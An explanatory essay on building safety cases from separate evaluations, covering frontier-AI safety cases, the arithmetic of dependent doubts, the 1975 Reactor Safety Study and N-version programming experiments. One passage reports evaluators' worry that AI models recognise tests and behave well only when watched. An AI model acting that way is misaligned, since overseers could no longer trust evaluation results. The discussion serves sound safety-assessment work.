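# Combining separately validated evaluations into a safety case: what the evidence supports

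## What a safety case combines, and how doubts add up

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and driverless cars. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been trying to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A substantial safety case draws on many separate pieces of work, such as laboratory tests, simulations, expert estimates and records from earlier systems. Somebody has to combine these into a single conclusion, and can make mistakes in doing so even when every piece of work is sound.

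### Where safety cases come from

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases from the safety-engineering side, says the UK introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, for its nuclear industry. Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally checked designs against fixed rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of the whole system, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Under a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until its developer gives a convincing argument that it is safe.

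Buhl and colleagues cite complaints that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise and rubber-stamps the system.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, took up the method in 2024. It reasoned that models at the time lacked the capabilities to pose the gravest risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so developers could rely on capability tests alone. It expected more capable models to need other arguments. Because developers take different technical approaches, AISI also wanted a format that let each of them argue from its own design. Anthropic had already sketched "affirmative cases" for a higher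 tier of its safety policy, and Google DeepMind had already included a safety case, with a red team trying to break the safeguards, as one of its levels of protection.

OpenAI took up safety cases later. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) described them as an "aspirational north star", and about seven weeks later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) included them among the company's new processes. Developers' use of safety cases is largely voluntary. The UK has no legislation on frontier AI safety, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of safety evidence before release and the lack of independent verification among ten gaps in the country's framework.

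### The parts of a case

The top-level claim is the conclusion that the whole safety case has to establish. For an imaginary model open to anyone with a free account, Buhl and colleagues sketch a case whose top-level claim is that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. No test measures that probability, so the sketch breaks the claim into smaller ones. Experts set red lines for dangerous capabilities, and evaluations show that the model falls short of each line. Each result supports a leaf claim, a claim at the bottom of the argument that rests directly on evidence. The sketch is an inability argument because the whole argument depends on the model being unable to do the harm even if it tried.

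A side-claim has to justify the step from the leaf claims to the top claim. Here it would be something like "a model that falls short of all these red lines has no other route to killing a thousand people." That is a strong claim, and the capability tests provide no evidence for or against it. Side-claims are also easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published AI template that puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between.

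A safety case also needs a scope, the conditions under which it holds. The imaginary developer in the sketch allows a margin for a year of expected progress in prompting and in the software around the model, plus a margin for further training. Once real progress has used up the margin, the developer must write a new case.

A safety case combines kinds of evidence that don't share a unit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists both mechanistic explanations of a model's behaviour and structured expert judgement among its types of evidence. An expert's 90% confidence and a test's 90% pass rate measure different things, so anyone who multiplies them is assuming something about how they relate.

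In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for AISI, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues admit that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Their list of unknowns includes how to quantify confidence in an argument and how far evaluation results generalise. Both matter a good deal when someone combines results.

### Validation has a purpose and a range

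Validation means checking that a test or model measures or predicts what people use it for, within a stated range of conditions. The word "validated" means little without that purpose and range. The US Department of Defense accredits its simulations "for a specific intended use". The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) counts a model as validated if the real quantity lies within some tolerance of the prediction, and the intended use sets that tolerance.

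The National Research Council illustrates this with balls dropped from a tower. The experimenters time a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball in twelve drops, none from above 60 metres, and use the times to tune a model of gravity and air resistance. They then use the model to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres, with an error range. But nobody has dropped a softball from any height, or any ball from 100 metres. One could argue that the model should cover a softball because its size and density lie between those of the other balls, or that it may not because the softball's surface differs in smoothness, which affects the drag. This doubt may not matter to a user who needs the answer only to within two seconds. For a user who needs more precision, the Council describes the right way to widen the error range as an open research question.

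Combining two validated results relies on an assumption about how they connect, which validating each one separately doesn't test. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) gives an example from groundwater modelling. Hydrologists measure properties such as how easily water passes through rock, typically at a small scale, and feed the measurements into a simulation whose cells may be metres or even kilometres across. Even when the measurements are excellent and the code has been debugged for years, the relation between the small-scale measurements and the right value for a whole cell is uncertain and generally unknown, since these properties don't simply add up.

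Even a good fit between the joined model and the data is weaker evidence than it looks, because two wrong assumptions can cancel each other out and make a faulty model match past observations. Often nobody can tell when this has happened. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' forecasts with what later happened. None of the models had forecast accurately. Usually the modellers had misunderstood the underground system or hadn't anticipated later changes, and several teams had tuned their models on data from too short a period.

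Five studies is a small number, and the paper's main thesis is too strong to be much use to an engineer. Oreskes and colleagues hold that nobody can verify any model of a natural system, because no number of agreeing observations proves a theory true. That applies to every empirical claim, so it cannot separate a good safety case from a bad one. The tolerance standard is more workable. The paper does support the narrower points that agreement inside the tested range gives limited support to a prediction outside it, and that the connection between two good components needs its own evidence. Oreskes and colleagues thought the limits they described also applied to many models in artificial intelligence.

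A safety case built from well-validated evaluations can therefore still be weak, for at least three reasons. Small doubts about the individual evaluations add up. Doubts can also depend on one another, so that a single fact invalidates several results at once. Finally, results may not transfer from test conditions to real use. We can easily calculate how small doubts add up, and we can account for dependence if we know how strong it is.

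### A chain of claims

In a chain, every sub-claim must be true for the conclusion to follow. Take three claims, each 95% likely to be true. If they are independent, so that learning whether one is true gives no information about the others, the product rule applies:

$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.857$$

The whole chain holds with a probability of 85.7%.

Independence is a large assumption, and there is a way to do without it. Add up the doubts: 5% three times is 15%. The probability that at least one claim is false cannot exceed this sum, however the claims relate to each other, because the sum already counts every way of failing and counts any overlap more than once. So the chain holds with a probability of at least 85%. It also cannot be more probable than any single claim in it, which caps it at 95%:

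$$0.85 \le P(\text{all three true}) \le 0.95$$

The lower limit applies when at most one of the three claims can be false, and the upper limit when the claims are either all true or all false.

The product rule gives a result less than one percentage point above the floor. For a short chain of small doubts, wrongly assuming independence can therefore overstate confidence only slightly. Adding more claims lowers confidence far more. Ten claims at 95% each give 59.9% by the product rule, with a floor of 50%. Twenty give 35.8%, with a floor of zero, so the sum of doubts is no longer informative.

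Doubt about the side-claim also lowers the floor. If the developer is only 90% sure that the three claims together cover every case, the floor falls from 85% to 75%, and further testing of the three leaf claims cannot raise it above 90%. The figure is the probability that the argument holds, so a system may still be safe if one of the claims is false, but the argument is then no longer a reason to think so.

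Now suppose that the three claims have a common cause of failure, a single fact that would make all of them false. If this fact has a 2.5% chance of being true, and the total doubt about each claim is still 5%, the chain holds with a probability of 90.2%, compared with 85.7% for independent claims. The probability is higher because the claims sometimes fail together, which leaves fewer situations in which any of them fails. However, this comparison keeps the doubt about each claim fixed. A developer who discovers a common cause will often have to raise those doubts too, which can easily make the chain less likely to hold than it first appeared.

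### Safeguards in parallel

The opposite arrangement is a set of parallel lines, where one success among several is enough. OpenAI describes its own protections this way: if one layer fails, others should prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If the misses are independent, all three safeguards miss the same case with a probability of

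$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%, one case in a thousand.

Add a common cause that defeats all three at once in 5% of cases, and keep the overall miss rate of each safeguard at 10%. In the remaining 95% of cases each safeguard must then miss about 5.3%, since $(0.10 - 0.05)/0.95 \approx 0.053$. The probability that all three miss becomes

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.050$$

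The total is about 5.0%, fifty times the figure for independent safeguards. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause, so adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the total at 5.0%.

If each safeguard misses 10% of cases when tested on its own, the rate at which all of them miss the same case could be anywhere from zero, if their blind spots never overlap, to 10%, if they overlap completely. To measure that rate, a tester has to run all the safeguards on the same cases and count how often they all miss.

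Positive dependence, the tendency of doubts to come true together, helps a chain and harms parallel lines. Large safety cases contain both. A developer might need four claims to be true, one of which is that at least one of three safeguards will catch any given attack. Assuming independence would then be slightly pessimistic about the four claims and far too optimistic about the three safeguards. A reviewer told only that independence was assumed throughout cannot tell whether the final number is cautious.

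Evaluators worry that AI models recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them, which makes test recognition an obvious candidate for a common cause of error. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, this distorts every behavioural evaluation at once, and twenty more evaluations of the same kind would add almost no evidence.

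Stages of development can also depend on each other. Some AI researchers have proposed separate safety cases for separate stages, such as one for pretraining, the first and largest phase of a model's training. Feakins and colleagues object that dividing the case hides how the stages affect each other. The objection is reasonable, but a developer could divide the work and still record how one stage affects the next.

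### From the test to real use

All the figures so far depend on the 5% and the 10% being correct. In practice such numbers come from tests, and going from a test result to a claim about real use is called transfer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, added that widening the scope from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, introduces more sources of variation at each step.

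A test can differ from real use in something as ordinary as the number of prompts. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* covers a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A model may respond properly to the first question but give harmful information later, after the user has gradually changed the context.

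Errors in carrying test results over to real use grow when the results are combined. Suppose each of the three independent safeguards missed 10% of cases in testing but misses 20% in real use. All three then miss 0.8% of cases instead of 0.1%. A twofold error in each part becomes an eightfold error in the forecast for the whole system, and the test results would not reveal it.

Tests in artificial settings still have some value. Mallen himself thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. How much a result transfers beyond those settings depends on the claim, and a safety case should explain why the result is expected to transfer.

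### What to ask of a combined claim

Readers of a safety case built from separate results can start by asking what was validated separately. A useful answer states the result and the purpose and range of conditions for which it was validated. For example, "The model scored below the threshold" is incomplete until the reader knows which version of the model the testers had, with what tools, and how hard they tried to draw out the capability.

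A safety case may combine its parts using the product rule, the sum of doubts, a simulation, a formal scheme such as Assurance 2.0, or the judgement of a committee. Each of these methods relies on a side-claim and some assumption about dependence. The safety case should state both in writing, because its conclusion depends on them even when they are left out.

The last question is whether anyone tested the combined claim end to end, rather than only its parts. Often nobody did, sometimes because there wasn't enough time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that at least twenty business days are often necessary, and SecureBio was examining only one kind of risk.

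Sometimes a direct check is impossible. The target from Buhl and colleagues, for example, is a yearly probability below one in ten million. Supporting that figure from experience alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 30 million years of operation without a single such event. This is why developers combine smaller results. They can sometimes use the same combined model to forecast something more frequent, such as the rate of minor accidents, and compare the forecast with what happens.

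## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study: component failure rates combined into an accident forecast

In the early 1970s, US officials wanted to know how often a nuclear reactor's core would melt. They couldn't measure the rate because this had never happened in an American reactor of the type then in commercial use, so they commissioned a calculation that started from the failure rates of pumps, valves and pipes. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team, which spent three years and about four million dollars on the study.

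Earlier estimates had varied enormously, according to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). In the 1960s one contractor could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, based partly on data and partly on judgement, put the probability between one in a hundred million and one in ten thousand trillion. Stephen Hanauer, the government adviser who met Rasmussen in 1972 to plan the new study, wondered whether they dared undertake it "till we really know how".

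### From a pump to a core melt

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches forward in time according to whether the emergency cooling works and whether the containment building holds. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as that of the emergency cooling, and traces back to the combinations of broken parts that could produce it. An "and" gate joins parts that must all fail to produce the failure, and an "or" gate joins parts where one failure is enough.

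Here is a short sequence with invented numbers. A plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core, and both draw their water through a single valve. A cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. Each pump fails to start one time in 100, and the valve sticks shut one time in 10,000. If these failures are independent, the probability that emergency cooling fails is very nearly

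$$0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0002$$

Core melt then follows a pipe break at a rate of

$$0.001 \times 0.0002 = 2 \times 10^{-7}$$

per reactor-year, or once in five million reactor-years. A full study repeats this for every sequence that the analysts think important and adds up the results. It can't include everything, because a real reactor has perhaps billions of possible paths through the diagrams.

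The failure rates were uncertain, so the team gave each one a range, nearly always using a log-normal distribution, in which a rate is as likely to be more than three times its median as less than a third of it. A computer then repeatedly drew a value for every rate and calculated the total, and the spread of the results gave a range for the total.

In this kind of sampling, the computer has to draw one failure rate for two identical pumps and use it twice. An engineer normally uses a single estimate for both pumps, and if the estimate is too low, it is too low for both. Suppose the 90% range for the failure rate runs from a tenth of the middle value to ten times it. Drawing a separate rate for each pump would then make the average probability of both failing about seven times too low, even if the pumps break down for unrelated reasons.

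### The forecast and its range

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the hundred reactors expected by about 1980, that meant about a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The stated uncertainty was a factor of five either way, so the annual probability per reactor could lie between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000.

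The team then estimated casualties for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population. It concluded that the hundred plants together would cause an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths about once in a million years. The executive summary noted that meteors were about as likely to kill that many people in the United States. According to a history on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, the summary presented these very low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified.

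After two years of criticism, the Commission set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis, with a panel that included past critics and defenders of the study. The panel published its conclusions in Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It considered event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the Commission to use them more. It could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but it was certain that the error bounds, a factor of five, were too narrow. It had no time to work out a better number.

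The reviewers gave little weight to some popular complaints. They accepted expert opinion where data were missing, and they thought the log-normal curves, some of which fitted badly, were unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two or three. They worried more about the steps that combined the data. Rasmussen's team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating the extra uncertainty. Yet many reactors in 1975 lacked an automatic pump trip that, in one of the two plants studied, cut the calculated probability of one kind of core melt by a factor of ten.

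The reviewers also doubted that the list of accidents was complete. Nobody can list every sequence, but the missing ones matter only if they add much to the total. In the three years since publication, nobody had found a new sequence that doubled or tripled the total, which reassured some of the group, but others had a "nagging uncertainty" about whether one would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the panel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the melt rate was well below the limit already set by experience.

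### Dependent failures and the square root

The group's harshest criticism concerned failures with a shared cause. To stop the chain reaction, a reactor pushes control rods into its core. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and it had no model it trusted, so it calculated two extremes. At one extreme the rods fail independently. At the other, whenever one rod fails there is a 1% chance that all of them do. A failure probability of one in 10,000 for a single rod reproduces the reviewers' figures: the extremes are then $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-6}$. The team took the square root of their product:

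$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

An ordinary average of the same two numbers is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which the reviewers rounded to one in a million. The answer therefore changes by a factor of several hundred depending on how one averages, and no data favoured either method. The lower extreme was also absurdly low, and taking a square root lets such a low bound greatly reduce the answer. Lewis and colleagues thought the team should have given bounds instead of a single number and carried the uncertainty through to the end. Instead, the square root hid the uncertainty about the rods, which was never properly included in the final error range.

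Engineers now often use a simpler model, the beta-factor, which Karl Fleming of the reactor company General Atomic proposed in the mid-1970s. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with its twins, such as a manufacturing defect or a technician who miscalibrates every unit in the same way. If one pump fails with probability $q$, the probability that both fail is approximately

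$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^2$$

In the example above, $q$ is 0.01. If a tenth of pump failures have a shared cause, both pumps fail with a probability of

$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.0011$$

instead of 0.0001. After adding the valve, the whole accident sequence comes to about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ per reactor-year, six times the earlier answer. A third identical pump would barely help.

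The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every unit at once. Common-cause failures are rare, so analysts usually pool records from many plants to estimate beta. But leaving beta out means assuming it is zero, which can make the estimated risk far too low. Wellock reports that General Electric once put the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion, while government staff used about one in 1,000. By then, a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany.

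The same kind of evidence can check the study itself. By 1978 the Commission's staff had data from 659 reactor-years of US and foreign experience, including one case of a disabled shutdown system. If the systems were tested monthly, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The staff's figures imply a failure probability of about six in 100,000 each time a reactor needs to shut down, four to five times the estimate in WASH-1400. One event is weak evidence, but it suggests that shutdown systems were less reliable than the study assumed.

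### Browns Ferry and Fukushima

A beta-factor covers identical parts that fail together, but not a fire that burns through the cables of several different systems. Such a fire happened at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975, seven months before the study came out. Workers checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the material around some cables. Cables for different safety systems ran closer together than the plant's own separation requirements allowed, and the fire disabled systems that were meant to back each other up.

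Seven of the reactor's eleven pressure relief valves failed early. The other four failed after five and a half hours, and only a small pump meant for another purpose could still supply cooling water. Staff repaired the valves in time. The reviewers gave the operators' improvisation much of the credit for saving the reactor, and noted that the main calculation left out this kind of help. This made the forecast too pessimistic, though the weak treatment of common causes probably had the opposite effect.

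Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to its report. The team treated the failure time of the last four valves as random, with an average of five and a half hours, and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner than that. But the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which had run out. Lewis and colleagues objected that by the same formula, a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

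They recommended dealing with common causes at the source and listed eight events to defend against, with fire first and floods and tsunamis sharing a later entry. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The emergency diesel generators started as designed, but a tsunami flooded the site less than an hour later. Only one emergency generator kept working at the six-reactor plant, and three cores melted.

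Suppose a flood disables every source of cooling in the example plant once in 10,000 years, with no chance of repair. This adds $10^{-4}$ per reactor-year to the accident frequency, more than eighty times what the pipe-break sequence adds, even with the beta-factor included. Better data on pumps won't reduce that estimate. The analyst needs a tsunami specialist to estimate how often the sea comes over the wall.

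### The Commission's response and Three Mile Island

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable. It kept the method, which is why Wellock calls its response a partial rejection. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, and that he believed Rasmussen agreed the study's stated uncertainty was too small.

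About ten weeks after the Commission's statement, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania following a minor fault. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held.

Defenders of WASH-1400 can fairly argue that the study had found that minor disturbances, small coolant leaks and human errors contributed a lot to the total risk, and Three Mile Island combined all three. The reviewers had complained in 1978 that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The study's ranking of risks also had practical uses before the accident. The study had traced the largest single contribution to core melt in one type of reactor to a problem with check valves, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978.

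A ranking can be right despite large errors in the total if the errors affect all the sequences similarly. If all their rates are ten times too low, the order is still right. But an accident missing from the study has no place in the ranking. Fire did not stand out as an important cause in WASH-1400, yet the Browns Ferry fire ranked second, after Three Mile Island, in a later review by the Commission. For that review, the Commission screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 for signs that a plant had come close to core damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, describes the review in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, but the ranking is the Commission's own.

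Some defenders went further and argued that the total was too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on studies for the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, concluded that the Reactor Safety Study's average was most likely twelve times too high and at worst less than four times too low. It also concluded, as the reviewers did, that the study's error bars were too small, and it put the factor at 13.

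### Fifty years of reactors

US reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts in that time is 0.25, and the chance of at least one is 22%. There has been one, at Three Mile Island. One melt is consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because a rate five times higher would fit better. If the rate were twelve times lower than the study's, the chance of at least one melt would have been only 2% or 3%, so the accident counts against the more confident defenders.

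The worldwide record covers more operating experience, but there is less agreement about what to count. The reactor-years below are rough totals, accurate enough to show how much the result depends on that choice.

| What to count | Number | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, US light-water reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Accidents, light-water reactors worldwide | 2 | 15,000 | 1 in 7,500 |
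| Melted cores, light-water reactors worldwide | 4 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,750 |
| Melted cores, light-water reactors and Chernobyl | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, with three partial melts in other designs | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

The study covered only light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, so it is fair to leave out Chernobyl, a Soviet design with a graphite core, and the partial melts at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Someone assessing the safety record of nuclear power in general would include them.

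Fukushima can be counted as one accident or as three melted cores. One accident brings the light-water total to two, and the study's central rate gives a 17% chance of two or more. Three melted cores bring the total to four, and the chance of four or more is below 1% if the melts are treated as independent. They weren't independent, because one wave caused all three, so counting one accident is the fairer statistical test of the forecast. But three melted cores are worse than one for people living near the plant, and a rate per reactor doesn't measure how often a single event will damage several reactors.

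All the counts in the table give a rate above one in 20,000, by a factor of about three to eight. Two fall inside the study's stated range, one is at its edge, and two are outside it. With so few accidents, the true rate could differ widely from any of these. The comparison also assumes that a forecast based on two American reactors in 1975 applies to plants in other countries and to plants that regulators changed after Three Mile Island. The record suggests that the central estimate was too low, but a stronger claim would be hard to justify.

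### What regulators expect now

Such studies are now called probabilistic risk assessments, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines their results with engineering judgement. From 1988 it asked the operators of all US plants to examine their own reactors, so nobody had to generalise from two plants to a hundred. It later asked them to examine fires, earthquakes and floods too. When operators use a risk assessment to justify a change to their plant, the Commission expects them to model common-cause failures, state their main assumptions and submit the work to peer review.

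Designers also use the method before a plant is built. EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA*, part of the safety documents for a British version of the EPR reactor, explains that engineers used fault trees and a calculated rate of core damage to balance the design. It also reports that the results gave reasonable assurance that the design met its safety targets.

In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published new assessments of five US plants. It reported that experience since 1975 had revealed kinds of failure that engineers had not properly recognised, including leaking pump seals and hidden dependencies between systems. It advised readers to view any calculated core-damage rate below one in 100,000 per reactor-year with caution.

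## Independently written programs and safety arguments with two lines of evidence

Two identical pumps in a reactor may wear out at different times, but two copies of the same program contain the same mistakes and fail on the same inputs. In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming to address this. Several teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a voting component outputs the majority answer.

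Suppose that three versions fail independently, each on one input in 1,000. The majority is wrong only when at least two fail, which happens on about three inputs in a million. Supporters concluded that developers could accept less reliable versions and spend less on testing. Someone suggested that hobbyists could supply the programs by mail order. By the mid-1980s Airbus had put two separately written programs in the flap controls of the A310, and Swedish State Railways was using a similar pair for signals around Gothenburg.

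### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Earlier experiments had either assumed independence or been unable to test it statistically. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested it directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each worked from a specification to write a simple anti-missile program, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project. About half were undergraduates and the rest graduate students. Most had worked as programmers for less than a year, though two had more than five years' experience.

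Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, so that no single set could filter out the same mistake from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that the million inputs, each representing an unusual radar event, corresponded to about twenty years of use.

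The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, we would expect two or more to fail together on only about 127 inputs. The test statistic was 100.5, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

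Some pairs were much worse than average. One Virginia version failed 2,297 times and one California version failed 936 times. By chance they should have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved versions from both universities, which makes it hard to attribute them to shared teaching.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but computers round numbers, so these programs gave wrong answers in borderline cases. In another part of the task, programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This made one version fail on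 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped develop N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much variety. They also cited their own experiment, in which teams wrote six versions in six programming languages. Among the 82 faults found before those programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

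In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together. In their own experiment, quite different mistakes in unrelated parts of the code had often caused failures on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested independence. They also argued that the UCLA specification, which was 64 pages long compared with six for their own, prescribed the algorithms in so much detail that the designs were practically identical.

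Their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment. They acknowledged that this comparison might be unfair, since the UCLA researchers may have picked difficult inputs.

A repeat of the experiment is better evidence than either side's arguments about method. A NASA-led team collected 20 versions from four universities, using a development process close to the one the critics recommended, and ran them on 921,000 inputs. As in the original experiment, the results were inconsistent with the versions failing independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports the work, and its co-authors include both Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly.

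Some of the objections still apply. All these experiments used students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one task they had set. One of their participants had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program failed on the same inputs as the program of a student with none, but this is only one case.

The critics also pointed out that if two versions fail in different ways, the voter can detect the disagreement and raise an alarm. How much this helps depends on whether the system has a safe state. Around Gothenburg, the signals turn red when the two programs disagree, and the trains stop. An aircraft that needs its software to stay in the air has no comparable safe state during flight.

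### Why separately written programs fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that programmers who never talk to each other can make the same mistakes just because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

Imagine all the programs that different programmers might have written for a task, and let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of them that fail on input $x$. Pick two of these programs at random. Each fails on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)$, and because their authors worked separately, both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all the inputs gives

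$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The product rule gives only the first term on the right. The second term, the variance, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the mean of the squared difficulty exceeds the square of the mean difficulty.

Suppose that 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, while 10% of programs fail on each of the remaining 1%. An average program then fails on 0.1% of inputs, and the product rule predicts that two programs will fail together on one input in a million. In fact they fail together with a probability of

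$$0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0001$$

or one input in 10,000, a hundred times more often. The two programs do fail independently on any given hard input. They look dependent overall because all their failures fall among the same 1% of inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty, so they invented several patterns of it. In one, the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000, and it took seventeen versions to get the majority's failure rate below one in a billion. Five would have been enough if the versions had failed independently. They also showed that adding versions can make failure more likely. If 60% of programmers get some input wrong, the majority among a large number of versions will almost certainly get it wrong, whereas a single version would have a 40% chance of being right.

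The model explains the experiments well but is hard to use for prediction. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes it as essentially conceptual, because nobody can easily estimate how much the difficulty varies.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programmers who use deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method gets its own difficulty function:

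$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs. It is negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly, and then the pair is more reliable than it would be if their failures were independent.

In the example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard for a second method. If none of these are hard for the first method, a program written by each method will never fail on the same input. If a tenth of them are, both programs fail on one input in 100,000. That is a tenth as often as two programs written by the same method, but ten times as often as the product rule predicts. The rate is as low as the product rule predicts only if the overlap is no larger than chance would produce, which here is 1% of the hard inputs. A developer who wants credit for using different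 methods therefore needs evidence about the overlap. Using different programming languages is weak evidence that the overlap is small, since a programmer can mistakenly compare cosines in any of them.

### How much voting helped

Voting still reduced failures in the 1986 experiment. According to the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply, the average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote among three versions failed on about 40. That is a seventeenfold improvement, but it would have been nearly five hundredfold if the versions had failed independently. These figures don't show whether the money would have been better spent on testing a single version, and hardly anyone had compared the two when Knight and Leveson wrote.

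The gap between seventeen and five hundred was detectable because the programs failed often enough for researchers to count the failures. US aviation regulators want critical systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Developers most need to assume independence when the required failure rate is this low, but Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption at such rates.

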